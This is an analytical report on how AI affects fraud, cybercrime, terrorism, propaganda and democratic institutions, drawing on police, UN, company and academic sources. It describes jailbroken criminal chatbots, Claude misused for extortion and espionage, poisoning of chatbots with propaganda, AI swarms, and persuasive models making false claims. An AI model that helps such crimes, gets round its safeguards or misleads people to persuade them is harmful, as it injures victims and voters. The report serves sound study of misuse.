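The FBI applies its AI label to any complaint that mentions AI. The count would therefore include a fraudulent fund that advertised an "AI trading robot", even if a person wrote every message, and miss a cloned voice that the victim believed was real. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI was involved. It did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to examine yet.

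| Type of crime | Reported losses | Share of losses with AI mentioned | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | 7.3% | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | 1.0% | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion | 0.9% | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | 2.0% | $40,100 | $30,400 |
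| Ransomware | $32 million | 0% | $9,000 | $0 |

(In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a payment.)

The average complaint that mentions AI involves a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700. This doesn't show that AI doubles what fraudsters take, because a fifth of the complaints that mention AI are about investment fraud, against 7% of all complaints, and investment fraud causes large losses with or without AI. Within investment fraud, the gap shrinks to 22%. In romance and technical support fraud, victims who mentioned AI lost about a quarter less than others. The large gap in business email compromise is based on only 135 complaints.

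Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion from 2024. Even if AI had caused all the losses in the labelled complaints, and there had been no such losses the year before, it would account for about a fifth of the rise. The true share could be higher because some victims never noticed the AI, or lower because of the trading robots.

### "4.5 times more profitable"

INTERPOL (2026) reported in its March fraud assessment that fraud using AI is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, a number that news stories have repeated more than any other about AI and crime. INTERPOL probably took it from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, because the same ratio appears in evidence that Jacqueline Burns Koven, the company's head of cyber threat intelligence, gave to a US Senate committee two months earlier. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026)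 compared scams whose cryptocurrency wallets had paid Chinese-language sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software, with scams whose wallets had not. Those that had paid took in $3.2 million on average, and the others $719,000.

These amounts are revenue, before the gangs' spending on workers, tools and bribes. The comparison also does not show that the tools caused the difference, because large gangs buy more of everything. Suppose that 10 of 100 gangs are large and take in $3 million each, while the other 90 take in $500,000 each. Eight of the large gangs and nine of the small ones buy AI tools that have no effect on their revenue. The buyers would still average about $1.7 million and the rest about $560,000, so the tools would appear to triple a gang's revenue.

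Chainalysis's other results suggest that something like this is happening. By the same method, scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and those that used ready-made phishing kits were 688 times more effective. The bought accounts can't explain a 238-fold gap by themselves. It also reflects who buys them, since serious gangs do and amateurs don't.

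Burns Koven also reported that scams linked to AI sellers received an average of 35 payments a day, against about four for other scams, and had median daily revenue of $4,838, against $518. Dividing revenue by payments gives roughly $138 per payment for the first group and $133 for the second. This is only a rough check, since it divides a median by an average, but it suggests that the gangs with AI had more victims rather than larger payments from each. That fits the earlier argument that AI helps fraudsters mainly by making attempts cheaper.

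### The scam centres

Many of these frauds are run from guarded compounds in South-East Asia, and UNODC has published the longest series of estimates on this industry. In 2024 it estimated that scams aimed at people in East and South-East Asia had cost between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 was $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion (Koroleva, 2026, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*). Losses had at least tripled in two years, according to South China Morning Post's *Asia-Pacific cyberscam victims lost up to US$114 billion last year* (2026).

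The later estimate also includes Australia and New Zealand, but Australians reported losing only about A$2 billion to scams in 2024, so the wider area explains little of the rise. Better reporting and counting may explain more. A third UNODC figure, from April 2025, is often quoted beside these two, but it measures *profits*. UNODC estimated that hundreds of industrial-scale centres made just under $40 billion a year in profit from victims worldwide (The Nation's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflexion point, UNODC reveals*).

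Fraud in South-East Asia is now comparable in size to the region's drug trade. UNODC values its methamphetamine, ketamine and heroin markets at $75 billion to $109.7 billion a year.

The tripling coincided with the spread of language models, but the industry was already growing quickly and had other advantages. Syndicates could launder money through cryptocurrency and underground banks, and hold workers by force in places where the police would not come. UNODC called corruption the "primary enabler" of technology-driven organised crime in the region, according to The Straits Times' *Crime gangs snare more than $88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific*. Satellite internet also let some compounds operate without local telephone companies, which might have cut them off.

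The compounds do not seem to be shrinking, as they should if AI were replacing their workers. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, put the number of people in the region's compounds at 300,000 or more. Koroleva reports that the industry has been advertising for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Swedish and five other European languages, which suggests that syndicates do not fully trust machine translation. The most likely explanation is that phone calls, like the final request for money, still need a person.

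Police in Europe see a similar mixture of old and new methods. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), an annual assessment of internet crime, describes criminals who use AI to write call-centre scripts and computer code, and to impersonate bank staff. They also use voice chatbots to screen victims. If one person in 50 who answers the phone is worth pursuing, a bot that finds that person saves the fraudster 49 conversations. AI clearly adds something here, although Europol does not estimate how much money it brings in.

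The same assessment describes a case that relied more on SIM cards than on AI. Seven Latvians ran about 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards, which let customers register online accounts under phone numbers from more than 80 countries. Criminals created more than 49 million accounts this way before police arrested the group in October 2025. Without accounts, criminals cannot send their messages, however well written they are.

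The agencies disagree somewhat about AI agents, systems that carry out a task from start to finish. INTERPOL wrote in March 2026 that such systems "can autonomously plan and execute complete fraud campaigns". Europol called them "a developing driver" of fraud, and UNODC said in July that it expected criminals to adopt them. These statements are compatible if INTERPOL was describing what the technology can do and the other two were describing how gangs were using it.

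### Experiments with phishing and romance

Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested how well AI writes phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link. They sent emails to 101 volunteers, who did not know which message was the test. Some got generic phishing emails. Others got emails tailored to them by human experts, by an AI system that had searched the internet for information about them, or by the same system with a person checking its work.

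| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with a person checking | 56% |

The AI matched the experts. An ordinary gang could not afford an expert for each victim, so its relevant comparison is between 54% and 12%. For a skilled team that already tailors its emails, AI saves time but does not raise the success rate. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for attackers with many targets.

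Someone who clicks a link has not yet lost money, and click rates vary widely between groups. When Heiding and the news agency Reuters sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older Americans in 2025, about 11% clicked. AI has also improved. The training company Hoxhunt, which sends simulated attacks to its clients' employees, found AI 31% less effective than its human specialists in 2023 and 24% more effective in March 2025. Hoxhunt sells protection against phishing, so it has a reason to publicise the danger, but it tested people at work who did not know they were being tested.

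Romance fraud takes weeks of conversation, which is harder to automate than a single email. The researchers who interviewed insiders from the scam compounds also ran an experiment in which volunteers exchanged messages with human and AI partners for a week. The volunteers trusted the AI partners more, and 46% complied with a harmless request from them at the end, against 18% for the human partners. There were only 22 volunteers, so the difference comes down to about six people, and the experiment did not test whether volunteers would hand over money. Still, it is the most direct evidence so far that AI could do the work that occupies most of a compound's staff.

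### Hacking and extortion

Unlike police, AI companies can see what criminals type into their products. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding tool to break into at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and steal their data. The AI helped choose which data to take and how much ransom to demand, sometimes more than $500,000. Anthropic judged that this work would normally have needed a team.

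The same report described a seller with little programming skill who used Claude to build ransomware and offered it for $400 to $1,200. The seller gained a good deal from AI, but the customers gained less because they could already buy ransomware elsewhere. According to Europol, gangs run programmes that let almost anyone sign up and carry out ransomware attacks with ready-made tools, and a new version of the well-known LockBit ransomware costs about $500.

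In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a more capable attacker, a group it linked to the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's AI model Claude against about 30 organisations. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, but only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and its reports to its operators sometimes included passwords that did not work. This was espionage rather than crime, but criminals tend to copy methods that have worked for governments.

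OpenAI's reports are less alarming. In October 2025 the company wrote that the attackers it had banned were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new abilities from its models. Both companies have reasons to slant what they publish, since dramatic cases make them look vigilant and dull ones reassure customers. They also see only their own users, so a gang that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in any such report.

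Warnings from outside the AI companies also need checking. In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found the first AI-driven ransomware, but this was a prototype by researchers at New York University, and no criminal had used it.

All of these cases date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* cites a contest in which an AI agent found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had hidden in real software. The report concluded that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in attacks, but that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. A few months later, Anthropic's Mythos surpassed such results.

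The FBI recorded no losses in the 16 ransomware complaints that mentioned AI. This is a poor measure of AI's role in ransomware, because victims rarely know what tools the attacker used and the FBI's figures leave out lost business and repairs. Europol reported more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and a steady increase in attacks. It names AI tools that help assemble code as one cause, along with leaked source code and police raids that split gangs into smaller ones.

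AI has made its clearest difference in sexual extortion and child abuse images, because offenders can now use ordinary photographs to make some images that would not otherwise exist. In AP's *International criminal groups use technology to expand in and beyond Asia* (2026), Inshik Sim, who coordinated UNODC's 2026 report, described "a huge jump" in such images. The growth of sexual extortion as a whole is harder to attribute to AI. Reports of financial sexual extortion to the main American child protection hotline rose by about 70% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, according to Europol, but offenders also obtain many images by tricking children into sending them.

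### What criminals say to one another

Criminals have little reason to exaggerate AI's usefulness when they ask each other for help, so their forums are a useful check on claims by companies and police. The security firm Sophos examined four of these forums in 2023. On two, members wrote fewer than 100 posts about AI in a period when they wrote almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency. Many of the posts about AI were sceptical, and some members suspected that the "criminal chatbots" on sale were scams.

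Many of those products were less original than their sellers claimed. In 2025 the firm Cato Networks examined new versions of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, and found that they ran on Grok and Mixtral, two ordinary commercial models, with instructions to ignore their safety rules. Europol also notes that fraudsters often use public models with bypassed safeguards. Developers can hinder such products by repairing the safeguards.

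*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), based on a search of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of forum posts, reported that AI had changed the cybercrime underground less than the headlines implied. Coding assistants mostly helped people who could already program. Beginners struggled to turn the output into anything that worked.

An older paper linked to the same centre, *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020) by Ben Collier and colleagues, helps to explain this. It showed that most of the work in online crime is maintenance, such as keeping servers running and answering customers' complaints. AI can do much of this work, which would lower gangs' running costs without improving their members' hacking skills.

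Forum studies would miss the people who could gain most from a strong AI model, because the most capable groups talk in private. Europol says that closed ransomware groups write their own tools and leave few traces in leaked or seized data.

### Terrorism

Terrorist attacks are so rare that a change in their number would be weak evidence about AI's effect. Europol's 2025 report on terrorism counted 58 attacks in the EU in 2024 (34 completed, 19 foiled and 5 failed) and 449 arrests for terrorist offences. Nobody could have distinguished five more attacks caused by AI from normal variation between years.

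The evidence therefore comes from individual cases and officials' judgement. In 2021 UNICRI and the UN's counter-terrorism centre found no confirmed case of a terrorist organisation using AI directly. But after the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, supporters of Islamic State circulated news bulletins read by AI-generated presenters. Europol's 2025 report described several kinds of extremists using AI to make propaganda. Groups that recruit across borders could also use it for translation. AI saves a small media team a lot of work, though Islamic State recruited tens of thousands of foreign fighters before such tools existed.

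Attackers have also used chatbots to plan attacks. On 1 January 2025 a man blew up a rented Tesla truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, after asking ChatGPT for information about explosives and firearms. The local sheriff called it the first such case on American soil. The attacker shot himself, and seven people had minor injuries. ChatGPT probably made little difference, because he was a serving special forces soldier and, according to OpenAI, the information it gave him was already public on the internet and came with warnings.

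AI may have mattered more in the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May. The FBI said the bomber had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. The bomb killed him, injured four others and badly damaged the building. But he also had an accomplice, who supplied materials and had discussed and tested explosives with him. Prosecutors did not have to show that he would have failed without AI, so the court records do not establish how much it helped.

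A chatbot can supply encouragement as well as information. Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, had told an AI companion that he was an assassin, and it had replied approvingly. In a 2025 report, Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism law, treated chatbots that draw lonely people towards violence as a serious prospect and recommended making it an offence to create a program designed to stir up hatred. His concern was mainly about the future, because there are too few cases to tell how many people chatbots have persuaded.

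AI companies sometimes have information about dangerous users that the police lack. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had closed the attacker's account in June 2025 because of violent content. Staff had considered telling the police but decided that the case did not meet the company's threshold for doing so. The shooting was not classed as terrorism at the time.

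AI can also help terrorists indirectly, through crime. INTERPOL found that terrorist groups in parts of Africa raise money from fraud, especially cryptocurrency scams. If AI makes those scams cheaper to run, it increases the groups' income, even if they never ask a chatbot for help with weapons.

### Mass-casualty weapons

No attack has shown whether AI would help someone kill thousands, so official assessments rely on tests. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models gave better help with laboratory problems than people with doctorates did. According to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological or chemical weapon.

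"Could not rule out" reflects the limits of testing, and good answers from a model do not supply a laboratory or materials. But concern in these assessments has tended to grow with each generation of models, and misjudging the risk would do much more harm here than in fraud.

### Whether attackers or defenders are gaining

Ransomware victims seem to be paying less often. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims, reported that 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 but only 23% in the third quarter of 2025. According to Chainalysis, total payments fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to roughly $820 million in 2025, although the number of attacks rose. Europol attributes the decline to companies getting better at restoring lost data, which has led gangs to threaten to publish it instead. AI may be helping more people to carry out attacks, but so far it has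 not helped them collect more in ransom.

In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI to widen the gap between organisations that keep their systems up to date and those that don't. A fall in the average ransom payment would not help a small hospital with out-of-date systems.

Fraudsters, on the other hand, are winning. The FBI's Operation Level Up, which contacts people who are being defrauded and often don't know it, has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024, but Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. According to UNODC, raids on scam compounds have moved syndicates to East Timor, Pacific islands and parts of Africa without breaking them up. INTERPOL expects fraud to escalate sharply over the next three to five years, and names AI as only one of the causes, alongside other cheap digital tools and closer cooperation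 among criminals (Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna*).

AI also helps the public. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to check whether something was a scam up to three times as often as criminals used it to run one. But victims have to be suspicious enough to ask, and skilled fraudsters spend weeks preventing that suspicion.

The most effective measures against fraud would work much the same whether a person or AI wrote the messages. Delphine Schantz of UNODC argues that "disruption alone does not work" and wants police to seize the money, but officers in Southeast Asia still need training in tracing cryptocurrency (CoinGeek's *Southeast Asia scam losses reach $114.1B*). Delaying large bank transfers would also help, but gangs get round the delays by having victims pay in cryptocurrency. About five-sixths of what Americans lost to investment fraud in 2025 involved cryptocurrency,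 and there is usually no bank that can reverse those payments.

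## Does AI make information warfare more effective?

Propagandists can rarely measure their success as clearly as fraudsters, who know a message has worked when the money arrives, and they have reasons to exaggerate it. In 2026 OpenAI found Russian operators asking ChatGPT to look for incidents abroad that they could take credit for in reports to their superiors. AI might help propagandists make cheaper or better propaganda, reach more real people, or change more of those people's minds. These effects are easy to confuse, but producing a hundred times more propaganda achieves little if nobody reads it.

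### Cheaper and more fluent propaganda

AI can greatly increase how much content an information operation produces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency, LKM Company, that used Claude to fill about 70 fake local news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The agency rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, apparently for paying clients.

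AI also improves the writing used in influence operations. An operation run from Iran invented seven Western journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and their pitches to editors, and placed almost 100 pieces in about a dozen real outlets. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studies influence operations, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago, according to KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

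Much of the remaining AI use in information warfare is office work. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to draft employment contracts, score radio journalists' articles for political content and recommend whom to fire.

Refusals by AI models slow such people down a little. Claude refused to name real individuals as militants for that operator, who then switched to anonymous sources. ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026)).

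### Who sees it

Investigators often rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which has six levels. At level one, posts stay on one platform and nobody outside the operation spreads them. At level four the story reaches the mainstream media, and at level five politicians or celebrities respond to it. Level six means a change in policy or a call to violence.

| Operation | Reach | Level |
|---|---|---|
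| Chinese-origin posts attacking OpenAI | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| LKM Company's fake news sites | Little engagement from real readers | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia, about 1,000 fake accounts | No evidence of spread to real communities | 2 |
| Russian promotion of the "International Burke Institute" | Few views for most posts | Low 3 |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts on FM radio | 4 |
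| Iranian fake journalists | Almost 100 articles in real outlets | 4 |
| Russian front organisation in Latin America | Public comments by politicians in several countries | 5 |

The ratings come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which found the operations among their own users. Operations that reached many people did so through a radio station, real editors or real employees. The Russian operation in Latin America ran a think tank whose local staff produced most of its original material and apparently did not know whom they worked for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operation was the first level-five case OpenAI had disrupted.

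The operators also posed as a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed many Poles. A Polish news report on one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. The operators could have done this with a forged letter in 1980. They made only a minority of their fake material with AI, which they mostly used to write reports to their bosses.

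In a smaller case, an operator linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Telegram brand, used AI to generate seven posts from a single prompt, and six accounts on X published them. The most popular post got more than 150,000 views and the least popular got 57. The likely reason, according to Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign*, is that the accounts' followers ranged from 827 to more than 600,000. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI also concluded that the popularity of the accounts mattered more than the use of AI.

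Observers outside the AI companies have found much the same. Graphika, a firm that maps social networks, examined nine operations in 2025, including some linked to the Chinese and Russian governments, and found a lot of low-quality AI material that few real people engaged with. The EU's diplomatic service counted 505 incidents of foreign manipulation in the year to November 2024, involving about 38,000 channels, but the number of channels does not measure how many people were watching.

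These cases may understate AI's reach for two reasons. Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, which partly explains their low ratings. And the most successful operations may be ones nobody has noticed, including any that run open-weight models on their own computers.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state material in many languages. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) think its real audience is the software that collects text for language models, because its pages are clumsy, few people visit them, and its articles are duplicated across hundreds of domains. On this theory, called "LLM grooming", the falsehoods enter a model's training data and later appear in its answers.

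In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network, and they repeated the stories in about a third of their answers. Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots a different set of questions and found that only about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, usually on subjects that better sources had hardly covered.

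The second team blamed "data voids", topics on which a search returns little reliable material. Suppose the Pravda network publishes 200 articles on a subject. They make up a sixth of what a chatbot can find if 1,000 reliable articles exist, but 99% if only two do, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. NewsGuard had chosen stories that the network was pushing, so many of its questions probably fell into data voids.

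Gaps in search results explain the low figure better than grooming does, though neither test covered the training data. The remedy depends on the cause, because a company can drop a few hundred known domains from its search results in an afternoon, but removing a falsehood a model has learned takes much more work.

### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiment on whether chatbots change minds. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, rating their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

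Telling a model to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the person, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. The combination of model, instructions and training estimated to be most persuasive would shift opinion by about 16 points, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed.

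The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. In the strongest combination, they made 22 checkable claims per conversation instead of the usual six or so, and 30% of them were inaccurate, up from 16%. The inaccuracy was apparently a by-product, since a model told to make up information was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of true ones.

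The team also trained an open-weight model, small enough to run on a laptop, to pick its most persuasive replies. It then matched or beat a version of GPT-4o at persuasion, so a group could use a persuasive model without relying on a company that could cut off its access.

A companion study in *Nature*, led by Hause Lin, used real elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opponents by about 10 points, perhaps because Americans already had firm views on Trump. In all three countries, the chatbots backing right-wing candidates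 made more false claims.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested AI against skilled human persuaders. They paid the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000 and let the debaters, who included four world champions, choose the issues.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
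|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage was speed. It sent replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the team limited the AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. When participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, the AI increased donations to Save the Children by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers whose firm had raised funds for that charity for years.

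Participants could hardly tell when their partner was saying false things, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones.

### From a paid conversation to a campaign

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to talk. A typical conversation in the 2026 study lasted 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long with a political bot that messaged them uninvited. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, says it is hard to get people to engage at all. In a real campaign, opponents would also respond.

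The effects also fade. When the British team contacted its participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had vanished. Two points after one chat is still more than most campaigners could expect, but a campaign would have to hold its conversations just before the vote to get the full effect.

In a hypothetical example, a party messages a million voters, and 1% of them have a full conversation with its bot. If each conversation shifted opinion by ten points, and a shift that size changed one vote in ten, which is generous, the party would gain 1,000 votes from 10,000 conversations on the eve of the election. If the conversations took place six months earlier and 15% of the effect survived, it would gain 150. An advertisement that changed one vote in 500 would also win 1,000 votes if half a million people saw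 it.

Conversation may not be the most persuasive format. The 2025 British experiments found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, but *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one in the United States.

The closest thing to a field test is an experiment that many people considered unethical. From late 2024, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They reported that these comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones. The researchers decided not to publish after the forum's moderators complained. The result may not carry over to other forums, because users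 of this one want to hear counter-arguments. But they were not paid to read the comments, and apparently none of them noticed that AI had written them.

### Swarms

Schroeder and 21 co-authors argue in a January 2026 *Science* paper that the next step is the "malicious AI swarm". They define it as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions as they happen, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. A swarm can avoid posting the same thing at the same time, which gives away older networks of fake accounts.

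AI-driven information warfare would work mainly by faking agreement. Suppose 20 residents discuss a planned asylum centre on a local forum, 12 against and 8 in favour. If ten invented neighbours join in to support it, 60% of the participants appear to be in favour instead of 60% against. People who take their cue from their neighbours may change their minds without hearing a new argument. This needs only ten accounts that seem local, far fewer than a national campaign would need.

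Neither of two recent operations clearly meets the whole definition, since people still seem to have set the targets and the messages. In 2025 Anthropic found a commercial operation that had used Claude to run 100 personas on Facebook and X, which engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts and put staying power ahead of going viral (The Hacker News (2025)). The Malaysian platform of 2026, built by an Istanbul company, went further, with about 1,000 accounts, a warm-up period to make them look real, and voter records for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. But much of what it offered was fake views, including a million requested for the prime minister's account, and buying fake views doesn't require a language model.

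Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite the best evidence for doubting that AI makes information warfare more effective. During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran that campaign by hand, which limited its speed and its ability to learn, and that it also aimed to spread distrust. More labour would have helped with speed and learning, but the 1% were probably keen partisans already, and it would not obviously have reached other readers. This is the old argument that demand limits propaganda.

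That argument does not apply when a swarm targets one person or an operation deceives a dissident's friends. A thousand accounts abusing a journalist need only the journalist to read their posts. Anthropic reported that someone had cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. Deceiving a dozen people in this way could do more harm than a million unread posts, yet it would score very low on the Breakout Scale.

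### Elections and the Iran war

Recent elections count against the stronger forecasts. Before Moldova's vote in September 2025, a former editor of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to produce material for Russian state media and spread false claims about President Maia Sandu, but her party kept its majority. In Hungary, a senior aide to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán shared an AI-made video in which the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, appeared to announce pension cuts, but Magyar's party easily won the April 2026 election.

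In October 2025, the US Senate Republicans' campaign committee published an AI-made video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer saying words he had used in an interview but never spoken on camera. The Republicans lost Congress a year later. Chinese-origin accounts posing as Americans also joined the argument over data centres, a midterm issue, but OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation itself. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI has a stake in the issue because it wants to build data centres, but that its report did not blame foreign propaganda for Americans' opposition to them.

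These results can rule out only large effects. If AI propaganda had changed how half a percent of people voted, no poll could have separated that effect from everything else in the campaign, and a shift of that size decides some races.

War gives propagandists a better opportunity, because people want pictures immediately and few real ones are available. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify found that the three most-viewed fake videos had more than 100 million views in total, more than any of the covert operations above is known to have reached. Many of the accounts spreading such videos seemed to want followers or advertising money rather than to help either side win.

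The fake Iranian journalists published more often after the war began in February 2026, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026). The same operation's social media comments mostly drew likes and replies in single or double digits, many of them from its own accounts. An Iranian group's AI-made, Lego-style cartoons mocking Trump did far better. Nobody mistook them for real footage, and they spread because people found them funny, so labels and detectors would have made little difference.

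### Dismissing the truth as fake

AI can also help liars who don't use it, such as a corrupt minister who dismisses a genuine recording as a forgery. Law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this benefit. In September 2025 Trump said that a video of an object falling from a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already treated it as genuine. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

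Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to test whether politicians can regain support by falsely calling true stories misinformation. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals, followed by invented responses from the politician. False claims of misinformation won back more support than silence or an apology, among supporters and opponents alike. The claims worked against written reports but hardly at all against video, and they did not lower people's general trust in the media.

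The finding that denials don't work against video is the one most likely to be out of date. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing fake video and participants had good reason to trust what they saw. Somebody should repeat them now. Denials could start to work against video without a single fake having succeeded, and if they have, that would be AI's clearest contribution so far to the world of "Turmoil", where no one is sure what to believe.

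### Companies as propagandists

Private firms, such as LKM Company and the Istanbul firm behind the Malaysian platform, already sell influence. OpenAI thought a hired contractor had probably created the Iranian journalists. One of Rybar's draft proposals for interference in Africa had a price of up to $600,000 a year. These are small businesses that rent AI from others, unlike the mega-corporations in the 2050 scenarios.

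Large companies already have their users' attention, and the best evidence on what they could do with it comes from social media feeds. In a 2023 experiment on X, published in *Nature* in 2026, researchers moved some users from a chronological feed to the company's ranked one, and those users shifted towards more conservative positions on several issues. Moving other users from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not reverse the effect. A similar experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no detectable change in political attitudes after three months. Ranking can therefore affect political views, but it doesn't always, and neither experiment showed that a company intended to change users' politics.

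In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Two months later, users noticed that Grok was searching for Musk's own opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects, and xAI changed Grok's instructions again. Both problems were crude enough that users caught them within days.

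A subtle slant in a chatbot's answers would be harder to catch. Suppose 300,000 people in the invented electorate of a million ask a chatbot about the election, and the slant changes one in 100 of their votes. That is 3,000 votes, three times what the party's bot won on the eve of the election, with no fake accounts or messages. The British team points out that even if both sides in a contest can use the best AI, its supplier can decide which positions it will argue for.

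Nobody has shown that an AI company has done this on purpose. It would be easier to test for than a covert campaign, because outsiders can put the same political questions to every chatbot each week and compare the answers. But they could not see what a chatbot tells a particular user whose history it remembers.

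## Does AI weaken democratic institutions?

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg measures democratic erosion by asking more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to score countries on hundreds of features. These include whether the government censors the media, whether courts and parliament can restrain the ruler, and whether elections are clean. V-Dem combines many of the scores into a Liberal Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1. It counts an aspect of a country's democracy as having declined over ten years only if the score fell by at least 0.05 and the margins of error do not overlap.

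In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. How far democracy has declined worldwide depends on how much weight each country gets.

| Countries weighted by | Peak of the index | Fall by 2025 | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all count equally) | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Same as 1995 |
| Population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Same as 1978 |
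| Size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | more than 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

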